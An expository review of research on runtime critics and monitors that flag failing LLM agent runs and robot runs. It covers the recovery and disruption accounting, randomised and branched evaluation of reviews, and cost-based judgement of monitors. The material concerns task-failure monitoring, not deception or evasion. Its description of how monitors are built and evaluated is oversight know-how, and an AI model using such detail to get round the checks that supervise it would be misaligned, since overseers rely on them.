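No version of the critic improved any agent's success rate on HotpotQA or GAIA. The effects on ALFWorld were small. According to the paper's text, no intervention lowered success there, but three of the twelve results in its main table are below the baseline, all by amounts that chance could easily produce.

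Neither critic accuracy nor the number of interventions explains MiniMax-M2.1's losses well. Its critic was the least accurate of the three agents' critics, but Qwen-3-8B had the most accurate one and still lost more on HotpotQA than GLM-4.7 did. Without temperature scaling, the critic intervened 2.50 times per task on GLM-4.7 and 2.78 times on MiniMax-M2.1. With rollback, GLM-4.7's success rate stayed the same, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell by 26 points.

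A developer could not have learned this from the critic's offline scores. The result has also influenced work outside language agents. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on robot monitors, cites it as the reason for its control experiments.

### Counting recoveries and disruptions

A change in the success rate can hide larger changes underneath, since some tasks improve and others get worse. Vasudev and colleagues therefore pair each run with the critic to a run of the same task without it. For Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA with one of the random seeds, they report 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. Together with that seed's success rates, this gives the following table:

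| | Failed with critic | Succeeded with critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed without critic | 35 | 7 | 42 |
| Succeeded without critic | 11 | 47 | 58 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The recovery rate r is the share of the agent's failures that became successes, 7/42 or 0.17. The disruption rate d is the share of the agent's successes that became failures, 11/58 or 0.19. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) uses the same accounting, but calls the two changes rescue and regression, and argues that rescues alone are not enough to judge an intervention.

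Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, here 0.42. Out of N tasks, the agent fails pN, and the critic turns r of these into successes. The agent succeeds on (1 − p)N, and the critic turns d of these into failures. Dividing the difference by N gives the change in the success rate:

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

In the example, the recoveries add 7 points and the disruptions take away 11, so Δ is −4 points. The critic helps when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, or

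p > d/(r + d).

With r at 0.17 and d at 0.19, the threshold is a failure rate of about 53%. Qwen-3-8B failed only 42% of its tasks, so the critic did more harm than good.

The better an agent is, the fewer disruptions a developer can tolerate. Suppose the order-cancelling agent fails 30 of 100 tasks and a critic rescues half of these failures. The critic breaks even if it turns 15 of the 70 successes into failures, a disruption rate of 21%. If a newer agent fails only 10 tasks and the critic still rescues half, the critic breaks even if it disrupts 5 of the 90 successes, or about 6%.

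Both rates include some ordinary variation between runs. A task that succeeds without the critic and fails with it might also have failed on a second run without it.

### What the threshold can and cannot predict

Vasudev and colleagues say that their condition, p > d/(r + d), correctly predicts where the critic helps and where it harms. But the condition is Δ > 0 rearranged, so it must agree with the observed change on the runs used to calculate p, r and d. A developer can use it to predict the critic's effect only by estimating these rates in a pilot and then applying them to new tasks.

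The researchers ran such a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The failure rate was 0.89, the recovery rate 0.12 and the disruption rate 0.56. The threshold is then 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 0.82. Since 0.89 is higher, the condition favours the critic even though it spoiled more than half of the agent's successes. The agent had so few successes that there was little to lose. The expected gain is

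Δ = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045,

or 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 points that the researchers observed with rollback in the pilot.

The gain was smaller in the full evaluation on 202 tasks. The paper's text repeats the figure of 4.7 points for rollback, but its tables show 2.1 points without temperature scaling and 1.1 with it. The tables are more reliable because they include the success rates for each seed. The largest gain, 2.8 points, came from the appended warning without temperature scaling.

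The pilot therefore predicted the direction of the gain correctly, but not its size. The failure rate in the full evaluation was 0.94, higher than in the pilot. Putting 0.94 into the formula with the pilot's r and d gives an expected gain of about 8 points, almost four times what rollback achieved. This is probably because r and d change along with p. If the agent fails more often because the tasks are harder, those failures are probably harder to rescue as well. A developer can't measure r and d on one set of tasks and update only p for another.

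This is one correct forecast of direction for one agent, and the disruption rate behind it was estimated from very few successful pilot runs. The evidence from GLM-4.7 on ALFWorld is weaker. The researchers give a threshold of 74% and a failure rate of 85%, so the critic should clearly help, but the four versions changed the success rate by −1.3 to +1.1 points. They haven't tested whether a pilot on one kind of task works for another, and they consider it unlikely.

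The paper also reports recovery and disruption rates for each agent over HotpotQA and GAIA combined, but these don't fit its success rates, which are the safer evidence. For MiniMax-M2.1, it lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged. It gives a disruption rate of 0.35, but the fall from 64% to 38% on HotpotQA requires a rate of at least 0.41, and the losses on GAIA require an even higher one. For GLM-4.7, the listed 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions imply a substantial gain that the main table doesn't show.

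### Testing whether a change is real

In the Qwen-3-8B example, the critic disrupted 11 tasks and rescued 7. An exact McNemar test can check whether this difference could be due to chance, excluding the 82 tasks whose outcome stayed the same. If the critic had no effect on average, each of the 18 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a disruption or a rescue, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7, in either direction, would be 0.48. These 100 tasks alone are therefore no evidence that the critic harmed Qwen-3-8B.

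The result is different for MiniMax-M2.1. With one seed, rollback without temperature scaling reduced its successes on HotpotQA from 61 to 40. The agent failed 39 tasks on its own, so there can't have been more than 39 recoveries. With 39 recoveries, there would have been 60 disruptions, and the test would give a p-value of about 0.04. With fewer recoveries, the p-value would be smaller. The other two seeds showed losses of 34 and 23 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

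The test treats every changed task as separate evidence. Pooling three runs of 100 tasks as if they were 300 different tasks would be wrong, because a task that is easy to disrupt once may be easy to disrupt again. Vasudev and colleagues used a paired bootstrap instead. They randomly resampled the tasks in their results 10,000 times, keeping each task's runs with and without the critic together, and measured how much the difference in success varied.

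The gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld, from 35 successes without the critic to 52 with it in 606 runs each, has a one-sided p-value of 0.014 by this method. The researchers had tried four versions of the critic, which gave them four chances to find a gain. They say they correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, but their tables show uncorrected p-values. If 0.014 is also uncorrected, the correction would multiply it by four to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers treat the gain as an indication of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

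### Changing the threshold, the timing and the critic

A bad threshold does not seem to explain the critic's poor results. The researchers tested rollback with Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA at six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. The success rates were 51%, 43%, 51%, 54%, 52% and 48%, so even the best threshold, 0.7, was 3 points below the 57% the agent achieved alone. The ranking of the thresholds means little, because the results rise and fall without a clear pattern, and the 0.6 threshold gave 51% in this test but 54.7% in the main experiment with the same settings.

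They also compared the critic with rules that don't predict anything:

| When rollback happens | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic intervenes | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's failure score exceeds 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic's failure score exceeds 0.7 | 54.0% |

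The fairest comparison is with random intervention at the same rate as the critic. Despite an AUROC of 0.982 for this agent, the critic beat random timing by only 2 points. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all, and that better timing makes little difference. That may be right, but if the critic's score is the 54.7% from the main experiment, its advantage over random timing is nearly 6 points. With three runs of each of the 100 tasks, the study can reliably detect differences of about 5 points, so it remains unclear how much the critic's timing helps.

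A larger critic was no more accurate on the researchers' data. They trained critics with 14 billion parameters in four configurations, with AUROCs ranging from 0.752 to 0.927. The small critic reached 0.936, while the large one reached 0.905 with the same training settings. The researchers blame a lack of varied training data, which is plausible given that all the tasks came from two benchmarks. They used only the small critic in live runs, so we don't know what a more accurate one would have achieved.

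The wording of the feedback affected agents differently. Removing the text from the appended-warning version raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 52.0% but lowered GLM-4.7's from 71.0% to 68.7%. The researchers also replaced the standard warning with a longer, context-aware message, whose template began with the word "STOP" and included the predicted probability of failure. Qwen-3-8B's success rate then rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. A critic's AUROC would be the same with either message. Because the longer message changed both tone and content, the experiment can't show which made the difference.

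### Harm in the first two steps

According to Vasudev and colleagues, every disruption occurred on a task that the agent alone would have solved by step 0 or step 1. In one task, the agent had to give a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Alone, it immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". With the critic, it went through three interventions and answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. In another task, the agent had correctly reasoned that two novelists each published more than 15 bestsellers, but after one intervention it returned a line of code instead of "yes".

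The recoveries also involved quick answers. Without the critic, the agent guessed Carter when asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums. With the critic on, it did some research after three interventions and found the correct answer, Seals. Pushing the agent to look further helps when its first answer is wrong but is risky when that answer is right.

Interventions often prevented MiniMax-M2.1 from answering. On HotpotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. The agent kept searching and retrying until it ran out of steps.

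The researchers recommend allowing no interventions before step 2, which they say recovers 2 to 3 points. Two of their results don't fit the claim that all the harm comes from the first two steps. When they allowed rollback only after step 5, Qwen-3-8B still scored 4 points below its baseline on HotpotQA. This rule can't disrupt runs that would have finished by step 1, so either the drop is due to chance or the critic also disrupts some longer runs. On ALFWorld, late rollback lowered success from 5.8% to 4.3%, while allowing rollback at any step had raised it. Delaying intervention may protect an agent that often gets the answer right immediately but remove the benefit for one that usually starts badly.

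### Perfect intervention and perfect selection

To see how much a better critic could gain, Vasudev and colleagues calculated the gain from a perfect one. It would use the same rollback, but only on runs that would otherwise fail, so it would cause no disruptions and gain p·r. They compared this with perfect post-hoc selection, in which the agent runs each task twice without interruption and the critic always picks a successful run if there is one.

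The table shows how many percentage points each would add to the agent's own success rate on HotpotQA.

| Agent | Gain from perfect choice between two runs | Gain from perfect intervention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 11.0 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

The paper's text gives the gain from perfect selection as 11 to 17 points, but the table supports only 6.7 to 11.0. The advantage of selection over intervention is therefore 2 to 7 points, not the 6 to 11 stated in the text. Selection also requires a second full run of every task.

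Even with perfect prediction, rollback would rescue only about 11–18% of the failures. That limit applies to this kind of rollback and these agents. Telling the agent what had gone wrong might rescue more.

Perfect selection may be just as hard to achieve. In a small trial, the researchers used the real critic to choose between two runs on tasks where one had succeeded and the other had failed. It chose correctly on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM-4.7 and on 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. These samples are too small to show whether the critic does better than guessing, but the paper still recommends selection over intervention when d is greater than r.

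The selection figures also indicate how much outcomes vary between runs without a critic. If the best of two runs succeeds on 68% of tasks and a single run on 57%, then about 11 tasks in 100 fail the first time and succeed the second. On average, the same number succeed the first time and fail the second. The 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries in the earlier example are no larger than this ordinary variation, which fits the result of the exact test.

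### How far the results reach

The study tested one small critic, three agents and two simple interventions in one software framework. Its GAIA results come from 30 tasks, and the researchers estimate that the smallest effect they could reliably detect with that many tasks is about 12 points. MiniMax-M2.1's losses of 30 points or more are well above that threshold, but every GAIA loss for the other two agents is below it.

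The results therefore don't show that interventions generally harm agents that already do fairly well. Polezhaev and colleagues found that advice from a large model helped such an agent on retail tasks. Their intervention differed in almost every respect, including who decided when to intervene and how much the adviser could explain.

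## The case for estimating intervention effects from randomised or branched runs

Vasudev and colleagues had to run their agents again for every threshold, timing rule and message they tried. Other researchers instead ask whether a run would have ended differently if the system had intervened at a given point, which is a causal question, like whether a drug works. A developer can answer it for many policies with one set of runs by intervening at random or branching from saved states.

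### A coin flip at every decision

Sawarni and colleagues randomised interventions in τ-bench's retail tasks. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the test software holds the call and chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to execute it directly or have a reviewer (the language model GPT-6 Luna) check it first. The reviewer sees the store policy, the tool descriptions and the conversation, but can't query the database. It can approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The agent then continues until its next proposal, when the software chooses again.

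Before each flip, the software records the history

Hₜ = (X, L₁, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Lₜ).

Here t counts the points where a review could happen, not all of the agent's steps. X is the task, each L is the new information at one of those points, including the proposed call, and each A is 1 if a review happens there and 0 if not. The software records the outcome Y at the end of the run. The researchers don't need access to the agent's internals.

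Health researchers call this design a micro-randomised trial. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes it as randomising treatment at many points for each participant instead of once at enrolment. For example, a health app might select at random each day whether to send a reminder.

Choosing calls by coin flip makes the reviewed and unreviewed calls alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. If reviewers chose the calls themselves, they would pick suspicious ones, and runs with reviews would then fail more often than runs without them, even if the reviews helped.

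### Three effects of a review

Let Yₜ(a; π) be the outcome if the history up to decision t stays as it was, the assignment at t is a, and policy π makes all later decisions. The expected effect of one intervention at history h, which statisticians call a blip, is

b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h].

The effect depends on π because later interventions can repeat or undo what this one does. Sawarni and colleagues estimate three quantities. In the table, G is a group of decisions, such as all proposed cancellations, and g is the coin-flip policy. The policy π₀ never intervenes, and π_G intervenes at every decision in G and nowhere else.

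| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning in the cancellation example |
|---|---|---|
| One intervention, later ones randomised | τ(G; g) | Average effect of reviewing a proposed cancellation when a coin decides every later review |
| One intervention, no later ones | τ(G; 0) | Average effect of reviewing a proposed cancellation when nobody reviews any later call |
| Gain of a whole policy | Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(π₀) | Change in the success rate from reviewing every cancellation and nothing else |

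The two single-intervention effects are averages of b over the decisions in G that agents reached in the randomised runs. The policy gain is an average over all runs, including those in which the agent never proposes a cancellation.

These quantities can differ a lot. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong order and then proposes to cancel it, and reviewing either call would save the run. If nobody reviews later calls, reviewing the lookup raises the chance of success from 0 to 1. If a coin flip decides whether the cancellation is reviewed, half of these runs would be saved anyway, so reviewing the lookup adds only 0.5. A policy that reviews both calls raises the chance of success by 1, the same as a policy that reviews only one.

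A single intervention can also have an effect when the matching policy has none. In another experiment, Sawarni and colleagues looked at decisions that followed an intervention in the same run. A policy that intervenes only at such decisions never makes its first intervention, so its gain is exactly zero.

### Estimating the effect of one review

The simplest estimate of τ(G; g) is the success rate after reviewed cancellations minus the rate after unreviewed ones. Some of the difference will be due to chance, because one group may happen to contain more of the hard tasks. The researchers reduce this noise with an augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator, which gives each decision the value

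D = m(H, 1) − m(H, 0) + (A/e)·(Y − m(H, 1)) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))·(Y − m(H, 0)).

Here m(H, 1) and m(H, 0) are the chances of success that a statistical model predicts with and without a review, and e is the probability of a review, here ½. The terms work as follows:

- m(H, 1) − m(H, 0) is the predicted effect of the review.
- (A/e)·(Y − m(H, 1)) applies only to reviewed calls. It adds the error in the prediction, doubled because the coin selects only half of the calls for review.
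- ((1 − A)/(1 − e))·(Y − m(H, 0)) does the same for unreviewed calls, and the formula subtracts it.

The estimate for a group is the average of D over its decisions. Suppose the model predicts success in 70% of cases with a review and 60% without:

| Coin | Outcome | D |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Success | 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Review | Failure | 0.1 − 2 × 0.7 = −1.3 |
| No review | Success | 0.1 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.7 |
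| No review | Failure | 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.3 |

A single value of D means little, but the average estimates the effect of a review. If the true success rates are 80% with a review and 60% without, D averages 0.30 over reviewed calls and 0.10 over unreviewed ones. The overall average is 0.20, which is the true effect, even though the model predicted only 0.10. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the experimenters know e exactly.

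This holds only if the model was not trained on the run it is predicting, so the researchers split the runs into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four. Decisions in the same run share an outcome, so the confidence intervals treat whole runs, not decisions, as independent.

For an agent based on the small model GPT-5 nano, reviews helped both when it read data and when it changed data. The 95% confidence intervals for the effect of reviews were above zero for the tools that cancel orders and change items, but included zero for the tool that changes the payment method. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all reading calls was close to zero, but reviews of account-detail lookups helped.

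### Why a whole policy needs a model

To estimate a policy's gain, the researchers need every choice the policy might make to have had some chance of happening in the experiment, a condition called positivity. If the software never reviewed payment changes, the runs would contain no evidence about reviewing them. Random reviews also provide no evidence about rollbacks.

Even when positivity holds, too few runs may follow the policy at every decision. Suppose a run has ten decisions and the policy is to review only cancellations. The coin flip must match the policy at all ten, including those where the policy calls for no review. The chance of that is (½)¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so about two of 2,280 such runs would match. A developer could give each of the two a weight of 1,024 to stand in for the others, but the estimate would depend on only two outcomes. With 20 decisions, only about one run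 in a million would match.

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from runs collected under another policy. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model to simulate the runs that a new agent would produce, instead of weighting the collected runs. Sawarni and colleagues model only the effects of the interventions.

They use structural nested mean models, which come from the work of the statistician James Robins. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2015), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, regret that applied researchers have used them so rarely. In this case, the model assumes that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of features of the history:

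b(h; π) = f(h)·β.

For the retail tasks, f(h) contains 24 features, including which of 16 tools the agent proposes to use, whether an earlier call returned an error, and whether an earlier review changed a proposal. The weights β can change across four phases of the run, which depend on whether the agent has identified the customer, read an order or the catalogue, and changed anything.

To estimate the effect a review would have if no later reviews followed, the method subtracts the estimated effects of any later reviews from the run's outcome. If a successful run had two later reviews, with estimated effects of 0.10 and 0.04, its adjusted outcome is 1 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.86. Over many runs, the adjusted outcomes average to what the success rate would have been without the later reviews, provided the estimated effects are right. The method then compares adjusted outcomes after heads and after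 tails. For the retail tasks, it works backwards from the last phase, because estimating an earlier review's effect requires the effects of later ones.

The value of a policy follows from a similar adjustment:

V(π) = E[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ)·b(Hₜ; π)].

The sum adds the effect of each review that the policy requires but the coin flip didn't trigger, and subtracts the effect of each review that the coin flip triggered but the policy doesn't require. Suppose a failed run included a lookup whose review had an effect of 0.02, and an unreviewed cancellation where a review would have had an effect of 0.10. For the policy that reviews only cancellations, this run contributes 0 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.08. All 2,280 runs contribute to the estimate in this way, not just the two that match.

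However, the result depends on the formula for b. If reviews of cancellations help mainly when the customer is arguing, and no feature captures this, the estimate can be wrong without the confidence interval showing it. Sawarni and colleagues adapt the method from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2020), where off-policy evaluation also depends on such assumptions.

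This approach could be very useful for evaluating critics, because a critic can score recorded histories. A developer could use randomised runs collected before the critic existed to evaluate a policy such as "review when the failure score is above 0.6". The developer could also try many thresholds without new runs, as long as the intervention stayed the same. However, the model would have to include the critic's score as a feature. Otherwise it would estimate much the same effect for every review of a cancellation, whatever the critic's score, and would miss the benefit of choosing the right cancellations to review. Sawarni and colleagues did not test any policies based on a critic's score.

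### Nine policies from one set of runs

To check the method, the researchers estimated the gains of nine policies for the GPT-5 nano agent in two ways. Each policy reviews one group of tool calls, such as all order lookups, and executes the rest without review. The direct estimates used 456 runs per policy, or 4,104 in total, excluding the comparison runs without reviews. The model-based estimates used the same 2,280 randomised runs for all nine policies, with ten runs for each of 114 benchmark tasks and 114 variants.

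Both methods gave positive estimates of the gain for all nine policies, and their confidence intervals overlapped for each policy. For eight of the nine, the direct estimate was inside the model's interval.

This is encouraging, but the test isn't very strict. If success rates are near 50%, the difference between two sets of 456 runs has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a model that was wrong by a few points would probably pass. The nine checks share the same randomised runs, so they aren't independent. The policies also select calls by tool, which the model's features represent directly, so a policy based on a critic's score would be a harder test.

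The savings depend on the number of policies. With only three, testing each one directly and running a comparison group of the same size would take 1,824 runs, fewer than the randomised experiment. Randomisation saves far more runs in ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which the agent operates a simulated phone. The researchers used 3,096 randomised runs per agent to study 49 overlapping groups of tool calls. Testing each group directly, at 456 runs per policy, would have taken more than 22,000 runs.

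In ToolSandbox, averages over broad groups of tools hid differences between individual tools. Reviewing the GPT-5 nano agent's calls in the "time and calculations" group raised the benchmark score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Reviewing only the calls that convert a date and time into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6.

The timestamp result may be due to chance. Even if reviews had no effect, we would expect two or three of 49 such intervals to exclude zero. The timestamp effect's interval implies a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for 49 comparisons. Sawarni and colleagues don't make this correction, but they present such results as candidates to be confirmed in separate randomised trials planned in advance. For tools that the agent rarely used, the intervals were too wide to show whether reviews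 helped or harmed.

The researchers also chose the structure of the ToolSandbox model after seeing diagnostics from the data, and the intervals don't include the uncertainty this adds. They acknowledge that they tested fairly small agents on benchmarks that the best models may already have mastered, so effects could differ for stronger agents. Their decision points were easy to identify because software can recognise a proposed tool call. To randomise interventions when an agent sounds overconfident, a developer would first need a reliable way to detect overconfidence.

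### Copying a saved state

Random assignment compares different runs, while branching compares continuations of the same run. To branch a run, a developer saves its state just before a decision, copies it, and lets one copy continue with the intervention and the other without it.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used branching to evaluate runtime monitors, which raise an alarm when a robot seems to be failing. They tested two models that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The simulated robots moved objects, mainly in tasks from LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as sensor noise. They recorded 1,562 runs, saved the state every eight or ten steps, and ran 128,340 continuations from the saved states.

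In some continuations, the robot carried on with the task. In others, it followed a fixed recovery script before resuming. It stopped, lowered and opened its gripper if the gripper's last command called for this, and pulled back its arm. The researchers counted a state as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least 50%.

The same intervention can help one robot and harm another. On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 runs. Only 14 of these contained a state the robot could recover from by carrying on, while 33 contained one it could recover from with the recovery script. For π0.5, the total was 25 of 55 failures either way. The researchers also made two weaker versions of OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, and for these the script reduced the total from 50 to 43 of 51 failures and from 51 to 41 of 87.

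### The cost of an alarm

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compare interventions by the expected cost of completing a task, including retries. They measure this cost in resets, where a reset ends the robot's attempt and starts a new one. They weight time so that a typical successful run has a cost of 0.1 resets. A monitor is worthwhile if using it has a lower expected cost than never intervening.

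When the intervention is to stop and reset, correct alarms save little time. Without a monitor, a failing robot runs until the 220-step time limit and then needs a reset anyway, so an early stop saves only the remaining steps. One monitor counts the steps since the robot's arm last moved noticeably. On OpenVLA-OFT's failures, it raised the alarm at step 133 on average, which saved 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets.

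A false alarm loses 1 on an unnecessary reset and about 0.30 on completing the task again, but saves 0.06 on steps the robot no longer takes. The net loss of about 1.24 cancels the savings from about 14 correct alarms.

Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the monitor catches, s the saving from a correct alarm and ℓ the loss from a false one. The monitor breaks even when the share of successful runs it interrupts is

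f* = p·d·s / ((1 − p)·ℓ).

With p at 0.137 and d at 0.879, f* is about 1.0%. The researchers set the monitor's threshold to interrupt 5% of successful runs, but on new runs the monitor interrupted 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of no more than about 3%.

The formula assumes that a fresh attempt has the average chance of success. This assumption can be badly wrong for restarts, as in the earlier example of 1,000 agent runs, but it matters little here. Failed runs need a reset with or without the monitor. False alarms interrupt tasks that the robot would have completed, and these are probably easier than average. If the robot always succeeded at the second attempt on these tasks, f* would rise only to about 1.2%.

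### Monitors judged by their interventions

The table shows how many resets per completed task each monitor added when its alarms triggered a stop and reset. Without a monitor, OpenVLA-OFT needed 0.297 resets per completed task and π0.5 needed 0.255. The π0.5 figure for steps since progress is calculated from the paper's formula and data.

| Monitor | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps since progress | +0.084 | +0.085 |
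| Sudden changes between commands | +0.056 | +0.070 |
| Classifier reading the robot model's internal activity | +0.499 | not applicable |
| Disagreement between sampled actions | not applicable | +0.024 |

None of the monitors saved money on these tasks. The classifier ranked runs well by their risk of failure, but its threshold, chosen to give a 5% false-alarm rate, produced a rate of 26.5% on new tasks.

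The same monitors looked good as failure predictors. The researchers applied five measures of accuracy and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests. But none of the 15 combinations passed when the researchers compared their cost with that of never intervening.

Part of this contrast comes from weaknesses in the accuracy measures. Every failed run lasted exactly 220 steps, so counting steps was enough to give an AUROC of 1.000. When only the early part of each task was scored, the AUROC of the steps-since-progress monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A more careful offline test would have rejected some of the monitors. The researchers also used ordinary recordings to estimate the losses from stopping and resetting, much as in StopLoss, so this result supports better offline metrics as much as branching.

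The researchers needed branching to test the recovery script, because ordinary recordings don't show what happens after it runs. When the same alarms triggered the script instead of a reset, the added cost was 3.1 to 13.4 times smaller, so much of the harm had come from the reset rather than the monitor. Still, on the two main sets of tasks, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. The researchers then chose thresholds to minimise cost, and in five of eight cases the threshold never set off an alarm on the test runs. The best result was a saving of 0.006 resets, with a 95% interval from a saving of 0.020 to a loss of 0.014.

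Late alarms may be part of the reason. With the recovery script, the last recoverable state in OpenVLA-OFT's failures came at a median of step 64, but the steps-since-progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average. The researchers caution that alarms at random times would often come too late as well, because failures tend to become unrecoverable early.

Monitors did better where failures were more common. With the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the classifier reduced costs in three of six tests. The largest saving, 0.043 resets, came where 34% of runs failed. This fits the formula, in which f* rises with p.

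These results come from simulation and depend on trade-off values that the researchers chose. For the monitor based on steps since progress with OpenVLA-OFT, they also treated a typical successful run as equivalent to between 0.05 and 0.5 resets, and the monitor produced a net loss every time. They didn't include damage to the robot or its surroundings, so a monitor that prevents expensive accidents could be worthwhile despite many false alarms.

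### From single branches to a whole policy

Branches can give the value of a complete policy if it intervenes at most once in a run. The critic changes nothing before its first alarm, at step K, so the developer only needs to branch there:

V(π) − V(π₀) = E[1(K < ∞)·b(H_K; π₀)].

Runs without an alarm contribute zero, and runs with an alarm contribute the difference between continuing with one intervention and continuing with none. This comparison is not enough when the budget is three interventions, as in the experiment by Vasudev and colleagues. The developer would have to keep the policy active in one of the copies, and would then need new continuations to evaluate a different policy.

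Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested whether results from single branches carry over to live use. They branched runs of small language agents on ALFWorld's household tasks and recorded what happened if the agent carried on, quit or handed over to the stronger model GPT-5.4. An agent that carried on in a branch did so to the end, whereas in live use their controller made a new choice after every step, so it could let the agent continue and hand over later.

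The branch results were still useful for training a controller. On 300 new tasks, the trained controller handed over 35% of the time, and 45% of runs succeeded. A controller that handed over whenever the predicted chance of failure was high did so 48% of the time, and 37% of runs succeeded. *Agents' Last Doubt* also trains its controller on branches, by forcing one action from each saved state and grading the finished run.

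Branches also show how much the same intervention varies with the situation. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, had an agent on ALFWorld look at its surroundings again partway through a task. In some runs, they had first replaced its latest observation with an outdated one. They compared copies with and without the second look on 106 tasks:

| Latest observation | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Change in success |
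|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Outdated | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

The pattern makes sense, since a second look is most useful when the first was misleading. However, neither change is clearly different from zero, and in another set of 100 tasks the changes were smaller, at 0 and +4 points. Even when the observation was outdated, the second look caused ten runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

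### What branching requires

Branching works only if the developer can restore a saved state completely. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states, and in every replay the robot's joints moved exactly as in the original run. A stricter test showed that, in tasks with sensor noise, the observations in the replays didn't match the originals. The researchers had to fix the software and repeat the affected branches. Zhang and colleagues keep a replayed run only if it matches the original at every step.

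Simulators make it possible to branch a run by restoring an earlier state and continuing both with and without the intervention. Developers can't do this when the agent has talked to a real customer, who will remember the conversation, or sent an email, which can't be unsent. For such tasks, they can still randomise interventions, because each run needs to happen only once.

Branching also requires repeated continuations, unless the agent always behaves the same way from the same state. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time with or without it. If the developer continues each copy once, the outcomes will differ in 48% of cases, half of them apparent rescues and half apparent disruptions. Averages over many states remain correct, but the result for any one state is unreliable. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by making the agent always choose its most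 probable next word. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues continued each state four times per intervention, and 16 times where the result was close to the 50% threshold.

With coding agents, repeating runs may be the only option. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much time an agent saves after a crash by resuming from a saved state. The agent's software didn't let them control its randomness, so they repeated each comparison two or three times. For the later of the two saved states in each task, the noise in a single comparison was about 15 seconds, as large as the effect itself.

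Branching only at selected points can keep the extra resources needed moderate. Zhang and colleagues report that continuing from a state both with and without the intervention used about twice the resources of continuing once. They repeated both continuations five times at 72 points in each of two benchmarks, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The best choice changed at 4.2% of points in ALFWorld and 8.3% in ScienceWorld, mostly where the options were nearly equal.

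## Is the limit the critic's accuracy or the agent's response to correction?

The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested predicted failure well, yet it mostly made agents worse. Some researchers explain results like this by saying critics still make too many mistakes, in which case developers should train better ones. Others think agents often can't use a correct warning, in which case a better critic would change little and developers should work on what happens after a warning.

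Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "accuracy". A critic can accurately detect that a run is going wrong, which AUROC measures, or accurately diagnose what has gone wrong. A critic can be good at detection and offer no diagnosis.

### Small agents that repeat themselves

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) makes the strongest claim that agents are the limit. It studied agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and are small enough to run on a developer's own hardware. On 361 OSWorld tasks, these agents failed mostly by repeating an action that had no effect or by declaring the task done too early.

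The researchers first gave one of the agents, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, written feedback from its own model. A "Loop Breaker" looked for repetition and told the agent what to avoid and what to try instead. A "Verifier" checked the agent's claim to be done and, if it rejected the claim, listed what was missing.

| Feedback | What happened next | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loop Breaker | The agent repeated exactly the same action | 61.5% |
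| Loop Breaker | The run failed | 92.8% |
| Verifier | The agent declared the task done again | 73.4% |
| Verifier | The run failed | 75.9% |

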